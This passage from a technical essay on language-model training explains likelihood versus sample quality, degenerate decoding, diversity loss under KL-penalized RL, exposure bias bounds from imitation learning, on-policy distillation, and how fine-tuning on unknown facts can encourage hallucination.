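The penalty is just as small for text. If a model replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs with nonsense that never occurs in the data, and otherwise stays the same, its cross-entropy rises by $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ per output. Replacing half the outputs adds 1 bit. If each output is a forty-token summary, that raises perplexity from 4 to 4.07.

A model can also produce realistic samples but have a poor likelihood. For example, a program that stores its training images and outputs them with imperceptible noise gives almost no probability to images it hasn't stored. If a developer combines the two models, drawing 99% of samples from this program and 1% from the excellent model, nearly all samples look real and the likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below the excellent model's. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the visual quality of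 samples are "largely independent" for data with many dimensions.

These are artificial examples, and no one trains a model to emit noise 99% of the time. Likelihood training would eventually remove the noise, since doing so gains 4.61 nats. But when predicting textures better can gain hundreds of nats, the objective gives little incentive to use capacity on removing the noise.

Theis and colleagues also give a counterargument, which is that the noisy mixture works well at tasks that start from a real image, such as filling in missing pixels. The visible part of the image is far more probable under the good model than under the noise, so the mixture's predictions come almost entirely from the good model. A long prompt probably protects a language model in a similar way. It gives less protection against errors that look like natural continuations of a sensible prompt, such as a false date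 in a fluent biography.

Testing on unseen text doesn't remove the blind spot. As Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, explains, a test set contains only a few of the sentences that people could write. When a model gives probability to a sentence outside the test set, its score suffers equally whether the sentence is perfectly good or malformed. Perplexity may still say a great deal about what a model has learned, but to find out what the model writes, someone has to sample from it and judge the results. (Likelihood also has no notion of which errors matter more to a reader.)

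### The most probable output

In 2019, researchers found that taking a model's most probable output instead of a random one can work very badly, even though it is an obvious remedy if likelihood training spreads probability too widely.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation for each of 2,169 English sentences under an English–German model. Until then, researchers had relied on approximations such as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial translations at each step and drops the rest. Because every added token lowers a translation's probability, once Stahlberg and Byrne had one complete translation, they could safely discard any partial one that was already less probable.

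For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, while beam search scored 30.3. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences. The models ranked translations of the same length reasonably well. When Stahlberg and Byrne limited exact search to translations as long as the human one, it slightly outscored beam search on the roughly half of the test set they tried.

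The forward KL helps explain this. Suppose a model translates a sentence in twenty tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. If the model also has a one in 100,000 chance of stopping immediately, the empty translation is ten times as probable as the good one. The model would hardly ever produce the empty translation when sampling, and eliminating it would improve the cross-entropy by only 0.00001 nats, so likelihood training barely rewards fixing the problem.

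In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found a different failure in open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 passages from the web. When the model always chose the most probable next token, 73.66% of its continuations got stuck repeating a phrase. With beam search the figure was 28.94%, and in human text it was 0.28%.

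Plain sampling almost never got stuck repeating itself, but it often produced gibberish. The model's perplexity was 12.4 on human text and 22.7 on its own samples. The two would be equal if the model matched human writing, so the model was spreading its probability too widely, which minimizing the forward KL tends to cause. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gibberish to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are sampled too often.

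Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. The perplexity of the samples fell to 13.1, and a score combining human judgments with statistical measures rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The method helps readers but scores very badly on likelihood. It gives zero probability to some words that people do use, which makes the forward KL infinite.

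Researchers disagreed about the cause of the repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective itself and added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted repeats. Holtzman and colleagues thought human language was part of the explanation, because people avoid stating the obvious and so good writing is never the most predictable text. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found that the most probable outputs could still be bad in many kinds of models, and that making models larger or fine-tuning them did not seem to help.

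For reasoning models, the latest evidence is from December 2025. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They varied the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before turning them into probabilities. Low temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the top one. Every model looped at low temperature, including some trained with RL. (Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if a stretch of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.)

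At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the teacher model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. A student that matched its teacher exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers compared with 13% on easier ones.

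Raising the temperature mostly removed the loops, but the student's answers stayed longer than the teacher's, so the underlying errors remained. Several models tuned to follow instructions rather than to produce long reasoning rarely looped. Likelihood training therefore does not always make a model's most probable outputs bad, but it can do so even when the student learns from a good teacher.

### The price in variety

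RL instead scores the policy on its own outputs, so it penalizes bad outputs that the policy produces but not its failure to try good ones. With a KL penalty, RL minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model reweighted by reward, as derived earlier.

Suppose each good answer in the four-answer example has a reward of 1 and each bad one has a reward of 0. The spread model's expected reward is 0.5 and the narrow model's is 0.98. But a model that matched the data exactly would also get 0.98, so the reward alone provides no reason to keep the second good answer, as with B and C in the earlier example.

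Among equally rewarded answers, the penalty favours the original proportions, but only weakly. If the reference model is equally likely to write either of two right answers, the penalized objective is higher for an even mixture than for a single answer by $\beta \ln 2$. At a β of 0.001, that difference is about 0.0007, where a right answer earns a reward of 1. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.001, which outweighs the loss of the second answer.

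*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) tested what this does to a model that can't reach the ideal target. The experiment used sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which gives only 27 sequences, so everything could be calculated exactly. A sequence was valid if its first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when it chose the third.

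The best such policy by forward KL kept its variety but produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, even though its target contained only valid sequences, in the starting model's proportions. RL with a β of 0.2 put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, which are the valid sequences that a policy with such a short memory can easily produce. With a β of 0.05, it put 99.3% on a single sequence. The toy model reproduces both rows of the four-answer table, and a developer would want neither result in this case.

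Experiments with real language models also show losses of varying size. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that after RL with verifiable rewards, accuracy on a single attempt often improves while pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, gets worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to print either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary RL runs ended up printing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

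Training a smaller Qwen model on creative requests with a learned reward model had a much milder effect on diversity. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely moved, from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, and variety in wording increased. The claim that RL reduces diversity is therefore fair for tasks with one easy way to score full marks, but doubtful for other tasks.

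### How much of the loss comes from the direction of the KL

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues blame the reverse KL for the loss of variety. They propose starting from an explicit target, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its right answers preserved. Li and colleagues also think the choice of divergence is important and neglected.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They ask what the policy would look like if RL solved its problem perfectly, and find that the target itself often has little variety. In the optimum for the usual penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is

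$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, the exponential is $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits. The slightly worse answer effectively disappears, and a better training algorithm would only remove it more reliably. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, as it did for B and C. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result.

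At intermediate values, β determines how much extra reward an answer needs to make up for being unlikely under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two clusters of answers, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with a reward of 0.75, in which the higher-reward cluster is less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two clusters are equally probable when β is about 0.13. In their simulation, the preferred cluster changed between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

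They also examined a forward-KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which some researchers use in the hope of covering more modes. Adding such a penalty to the reward doesn't turn RL into forward-KL training. It changes the target to $\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the proportions unchanged. For two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards 0.1 apart, the formulas give these odds in favour of the better answer:

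| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | $e^{100}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

With a strong penalty, the direction makes almost no difference. With a very weak one, the better answer gets most of the probability in both columns. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that reward differences and penalty strength matter most. But the direction still has some effect. At a β of 0.01, the forward penalty leaves the other answer about 5% of the probability, while the reverse penalty leaves it almost none.

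Their analysis also doesn't fully explain their own experiment with 1 and 2. The rewards were equal, so a perfect solution would have kept the original model's odds, but the runs went well beyond them. Part of the cause must be how training proceeds. In the earlier three-answer example, RL without a penalty widened the odds because it reinforced the more common correct answer more at each step. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective and its learning dynamics, and not just to insufficient exploration. Dymetman's limited policy is another cause. The two camps are partly answering different questions, one about the target and the other about what a real model does while training toward it.

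If the target is the problem, a developer can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that have low probability under the reference model, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On the creative requests, the version with a forward penalty raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62 and scored better with a second reward model, but its measured variety in meaning stayed at GRPO's level.

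More variety does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties in mathematics training and found that the reverse penalty gave better scores, probably because the forward penalty kept the model more random than the task required. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few strategies.

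Simply strengthening the penalty also has mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare a strong reverse penalty (β = 0.3) with a method that keeps rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the penalty did better on both diversity (0.93 against 0.56) and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (83% against 80%). On the MathIR task, the penalty again preserved more variety, but its success rate was 21%, against 82% for rehearsal.

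A likely reason is the quality of the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a penalty preserves useful variety if the starting model is already capable, but holds back learning if it is weak. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's whole distribution, including its mistakes.

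## How errors grow when a model continues its own output

Likelihood training usually teaches a language model to continue text written by people, a method called teacher forcing, but in use the model continues its own output. If it makes a mistake that people rarely make, the text so far will be unlike its training data, which may make further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data, and they worry that it leads to compounding errors.

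### The thousand-token estimate

A popular calculation suggests that long outputs are very unlikely to be free of errors. If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.1%, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no wrong token is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it condemns long answers only under two assumptions. One is independence, meaning that every token carries the same risk whatever came before it. Suppose errors come in clusters instead, so that one answer in ten contains ten wrong tokens and the other nine contain none. The average is still one wrong token per thousand, but 90% of the answers are error-free. The calculation also assumes that the model never recovers. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, lasting errors occur at a rate of 0.01% per token, and again about 90%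 of the answers end up without one. (Reasoning models often do something like this, writing "wait" and going back over a step.)

The estimate does not include compounding, because at a constant error rate, doubling the length only doubles the expected number of wrong tokens. Errors compound when the rate rises after a mistake. In the extreme case, the model has a 0.1% chance of getting each token wrong until its first mistake, and then gets every later token wrong. A 100-token answer then contains 4.9 wrong tokens on average, a 200-token answer 19, and a 1,000-token answer 368. For short answers, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong tokens.

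### The bounds from imitation learning

The theory behind this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. SFT is its simplest form. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps in the task (for a language model, tokens). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse the learner $\hat\pi$ can do than the expert $\pi^*$:

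$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2 \varepsilon$$

The first mistake can come at any of $H$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each, and it can spoil at most $H$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about $\varepsilon H^2$, and on some problems it does grow with $H^2$.

For example, a skilled driver stays on the road, so recordings of that driver contain no examples of steering back onto it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. Then it drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the dataset, the learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. As in SFT, the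 expert provides the targets, but the learner's own driving determines which situations get labeled. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

For a learner trained this way, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \varepsilon$$

plus a constant. Here $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get the car back on the road within a few steps, $\mu$ is small. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

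With $H$ = 1,000, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $\mu$ = 5, the extra cost is at most 5 under the second bound. Under the first it is at most 1,000, which is no guarantee, since no run of 1,000 steps can cost more than that. But $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning in the second bound, where it is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, which may be much harder for it to handle than the expert's.

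### The dispute over exposure bias

These are worst cases, and researchers disagreed about whether language models come close to them. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles continued real openings and openings it had generated itself. If errors compound, the model should continue the real openings clearly better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. On standard measures such as BLEU, the advantage was about 1% or less at every length from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. Their scores for consistency with the opening differed by about 3%, again with no clear growth as the openings got longer.

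The model also recovered when its context was deliberately corrupted. When the researchers shuffled the words of real openings, it still wrote fairly good continuations, and the harm faded as it wrote more. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered the score by about 10%. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context entirely would easily pass this test.

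Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with longer texts. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 50-token prompts up to a length of 512 tokens. They used another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for the true distribution of that text. They measured how far the small model's next-token predictions were from the stand-in's, both on real text and on text the small model had generated.

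The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic. With plain sampling, the model's error was 39% higher than its performance on real text implied, and with beam search it was 70% higher. Perplexity barely reflected this extra error. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but only 0.40 on generated text.

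The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An excess of 39% is far smaller than the worst case, in which the error is multiplied by up to 512. If the excess grows in proportion to length, it would be under 5% at 60 tokens, the length at which He and colleagues found a loss of 1% to 3%. The stand-in is itself a language model, and its predictions may be unreliable on strange text. So there is good evidence that small models did somewhat worse on their own text, but little evidence that their errors grew out of control under ordinary sampling.

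### Why likelihood training can avoid the quadratic growth

The $H^2$ bound starts from a given error rate per step and leaves open how low training will bring that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out the whole path from demonstrations to performance for learners that maximize log-likelihood, as language models do. They assumed that the teacher is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. For a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

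$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ is now the expected total reward, so higher is better. $R$ is the most reward that one output can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student can choose among. The horizon does not appear. Suppose there are a million possible policies, $\delta$ is 5%, and a right answer earns 1. After 14,000 demonstrations, the student's expected reward is at most 0.01 below the teacher's, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. (A real network has vastly more possible settings than a million, so the figure only illustrates the formula.)

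The proof works with whole outputs instead of single steps. The student and the teacher produce the same text until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement anywhere in an output is the same whichever of them is writing. An output with a disagreement can lose at most $R$, however many mistakes follow. Likelihood training also works on whole outputs, because the log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens. A model that gives each of 1,000 correct tokens a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 1 nat on the text, which is the 37% from the popular estimate in logarithmic form. The loss therefore already includes the accumulated risk, and training reduces that risk when there are enough demonstrations.

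If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly with length. Before this result, only online methods such as DAgger had that guarantee for general classes of policy. The result depends on using the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If each step has its own policy, there is more to learn as the horizon grows, and DAgger can still do better.

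Foster and colleagues also show that interaction cannot improve the guarantee in general. They construct a problem with only two candidate policies on which every imitation learner, online or offline, can lose at least a constant times $H/n$, even though the expert recovers easily from mistakes ($\mu$ = 1). For teachers that choose at random, as language models do, the guarantee is weaker because the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$. Online learning again does not help in the worst case.

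Online learning can help a great deal on particular problems. In one example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move is very complicated and its second is simple. An offline student needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, but an online student can get it wrong and learn from the expert how to recover with the second. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but it anticipates the later work on weak students and strong teachers.

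### On-policy distillation, step by step

If online imitation has no general advantage, the popularity of on-policy distillation needs another explanation. The method carries DAgger's main idea over to language models, and Thinking Machines names DAgger as an inspiration. Its version works as follows:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt, exactly as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass through the text.
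3. For each token, the software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. Averaged over the student's samples, this difference is the reverse KL.
4. The software uses the negative of the difference as the token's advantage in a policy-gradient update, and the updated student writes new answers.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −ln 50, or about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the advantage is ln 1.6, or about +0.47, and training makes the token more likely.

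In one example, a student model was asked a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. The token scores therefore show where the answer started to go wrong.

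In the main experiment, Thinking Machines first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base, using a larger teacher model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The teacher was QwQ-32B. The student then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts with four answers each, raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT curve, Thinking Machines estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation SFT would need if the teacher's answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to generate them.

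The Qwen team at Alibaba had reported an even larger difference between on-policy distillation and RL. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the same test, RL reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours.

Thinking Machines also compared RL with distillation by training Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then using the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation, though RL was still needed to produce the teacher. According to the post, RL spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and distillation can skip that search once the strategy exists.

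In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents to make an assistant that knew them, but the training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. To restore that ability, they ran on-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
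| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost behaviour without removing the new knowledge. The score on the documents rose, although this stage used no documents.

### Teachers the student can and cannot match

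None of these experiments tests whether the student would have learned as much from SFT on the same teacher's answers. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison. They made each teacher by applying RL to a base model, then trained new copies of the base model to imitate it, some by SFT on the teacher's answers and some by on-policy distillation. The teacher and student had the same architecture, so the teacher was realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce it exactly.

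The experiments covered three tasks. In Countdown, a base model with 3 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to hit a target (8, 3, 2 and 1 make 24 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1)). Another model of about that size solved school word problems from GSM8K, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked on harder mathematics. SFT matched the teacher on all three tasks. On-policy distillation was no more accurate than SFT at the end of training, and it didn't train faster. The two methods also did about equally well on unfamiliar Countdown problems and forgot similarly little.

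SFT did much worse when the demonstrations came from sources the student could not match. For Countdown, these were ready-made correct solutions. For GSM8K, they were answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right, and the student ended up well below that accuracy.

The gain from 60% to 70% in the Thinking Machines result could therefore come partly from a change of teacher. The SFT answers came from QwQ-32B, which is four times the student's size. For the on-policy stage, the researchers switched to Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, because it worked slightly better as a teacher. If Zhang and colleagues are right, SFT on Qwen3-8B's answers might have done just as well.

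The experiments leave two gaps. A teacher made by RL from the student's base model is realizable, but it also writes much like the student, so either property could explain why SFT worked. Testing a teacher of the same size with different pretraining would help separate the two explanations. The experiments also did not include on-policy distillation from the two sources on which SFT failed. The claim that online learning does better in such cases is based on earlier studies and a theoretical argument.

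The argument treats a whole answer as a single action, so the horizon is 1 and errors cannot compound. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem with a short trick 999 times out of 1,000, and with a longer method the remaining time. The student cannot learn the trick. It could learn either of two longer methods, but only the one the teacher uses is correct. A student learning from fixed demonstrations can use only 1 in every 1,000 of them. An online student can try both methods and learn which is correct from the teacher's probabilities, which are 1 in 1,000 for the correct method and zero for the other.

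In general, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives an answer and the probability that the teacher gives it. In the example, $C$ is 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that there are problems on which any offline learner with $N$ demonstrations falls short of full reward by at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

If the teacher is realizable, the best student can copy it exactly, so $C$ is 1 and the obstacle disappears. The guarantee for online learning depends on how often the student's base model already writes the good answers, not on $C$.

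Being online is not enough, though, because the teacher's probabilities also have to point the student towards reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with outputs that are points on a plane, where a point earns a reward if its vertical coordinate is at least zero. The teacher's points scatter around (−2, 2). A student that can only move its centre up and down settles at (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A student whose two coordinates must be equal settles at (0, 0) and succeeds half the time, because imitating the teacher's irrelevant preference for the left pulls it down. (Likelihood training would end at the same two points, so the example is about choosing a teacher and not about choosing a method.)

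Real teachers differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student scored 25.0% on two years of AIME problems before distillation, 32.8% after learning from one teacher, and 27.1% after learning from the other.

A student model can do well without closely resembling its teacher. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it differ by about 30 percentage points both in the length of their answers and in how often they use words such as "wait", but their accuracy on the AIME problems differs by only 5.5 points.

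### What survives of the compounding-error argument

Length can matter again when the student is unable to match its teacher. Suppose that even the best policy available to the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$ per step. For a learner that minimizes its number of disagreements, Foster and colleagues give a bound proportional to

$$RH\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}\right)$$

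and the dependence on $H$ is unavoidable in general. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 1,000 tokens and an unavoidable disagreement rate of 0.01%, the second term is 0.1. But if the best student is close to the teacher over whole outputs, by a stricter measure of distance, likelihood training has a guarantee without $H$ even here. The old argument therefore holds for some mismatched students, and not for imitation in general.

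Longer outputs can also be harder to imitate for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. When Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert, the gap between the networks and the expert did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings, which gave the student more to learn.

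Finally, the theory counts how many demonstrations a learner needs and assumes that training finds the best fit to them, but training can fall short of that in practice. Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with the model's own answers. The teacher was realizable by definition because it was the same model as the student, so there was nothing to learn. The model still got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the training answers then come from an earlier version of it. On-policy distillation keeps drawing new answers from the student while the teacher stays fixed, so the student gets corrections when it drifts.

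## Why copying knowledgeable answers can teach guessing

A student model may be unable to match its teacher because the teacher knows more facts. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it can usually give the right answer when asked. In April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a lecture at Berkeley that this gap in knowledge is a problem for supervised fine-tuning in general, because copying well-informed answers can teach a model to make up answers. Researchers call a model's plausible but false statements hallucinations.

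### One question and two models

In an example from Schulman, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, a fine-tuning dataset pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the model learned the title during pretraining, this example teaches it to state what it has learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to guess. Conversely, a demonstration that reads "I don't know" can teach a model to give that answer even when it has learned the fact. The person writing the demonstration can't see which facts the model has learned.

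Suppose one model knows the title and another doesn't. Both currently attempt an answer 80% of the time and write "I don't know" the other 20%. When they attempt an answer, the informed model is right nine times out of ten and the uninformed model once. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If training can change the logit of each response directly, as in the earlier three-answer example, the average steps are:

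| | "Solo" | A wrong title | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model, SFT on "Solo" | +0.28 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Uninformed model, SFT on "Solo" | +0.92 | −0.72 | −0.20 |
| Informed model, SFT on "I don't know" | −0.72 | −0.08 | +0.80 |
| Uninformed model, SFT on "I don't know" | −0.08 | −0.72 | +0.80 |
| Informed model, RL | +0.26 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Uninformed model, RL | +0.13 | −0.26 | +0.13 |

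Supervised fine-tuning changes the logit of "I don't know" by the same amount in the informed model and the uninformed one. Reinforcement learning lowers it in the informed model and raises it in the uninformed one, because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right.

SFT teaches the uninformed model this particular title faster than RL does. But it also weakens the model's tendency to write "I don't know", which can affect its answers to every question, including those about other films, where learning "Solo" doesn't help.

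Leo Gao had already made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning is another name for imitation by likelihood training. People often act on information that doesn't appear in the text they write. A model that imitates the text has to guess the missing information, and then continues as confidently as if it had seen it. The mismatch can also be in skill. A model that copies someone who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator will use one just as rarely, even if its own arithmetic is poor.

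Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, developed Schulman's argument and concluded that models need RL to answer factual questions truthfully. He used "RL" to mean any training in which something outside the model scores the model's own answers. He also applied the argument to fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers. The two models probably know different facts, so the open model learns to make up answers when ChatGPT knows something it doesn't, and may learn to abstain on questions that it can answer but ChatGPT can't.

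RL can't reward an abstention the model never writes. If the uninformed model wrote "I don't know" once in a thousand attempts, the average push towards it would be about 0.0008 instead of 0.13. Schulman and Goldberg therefore both suggested starting with SFT on some expressions of uncertainty. RL can then teach the model when to use them.

### The confidence at which answering pays

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for being wrong. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

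$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, as in the table, answering increases the expected reward only when the model is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. RL pushes a model towards whichever threshold the reward implies, whether or not the developer thought about it.

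In the example, removing the penalty changes the uninformed model's RL step for "I don't know" from +0.13 to −0.016. The model gets a reward of 0 for abstaining and occasionally gets 1 for a lucky guess, so training now makes it guess more.

### Tests of fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. By this standard, 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

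The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training answer and the harm was large. On questions that the original model had answered correctly with every prompt, a model fine-tuned for 50 passes only on unknown facts scored 55.8%, compared with 98.4% for one fine-tuned only on facts it knew well.

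The damage grew steadily with the number of unknown facts the model had learned. When newly learned facts made up another tenth of the training set, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by about 0.3 points on kinds of questions that didn't appear in training, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to errors about who founded a company.

These fine-tuned models answered every question, so the experiment measured right answers turning into wrong ones, whereas Schulman's argument is about abstentions turning into guesses. Ordinary forgetting could also explain part of the result. In an experiment closer to Schulman's argument, Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model trained on it attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got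 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%.

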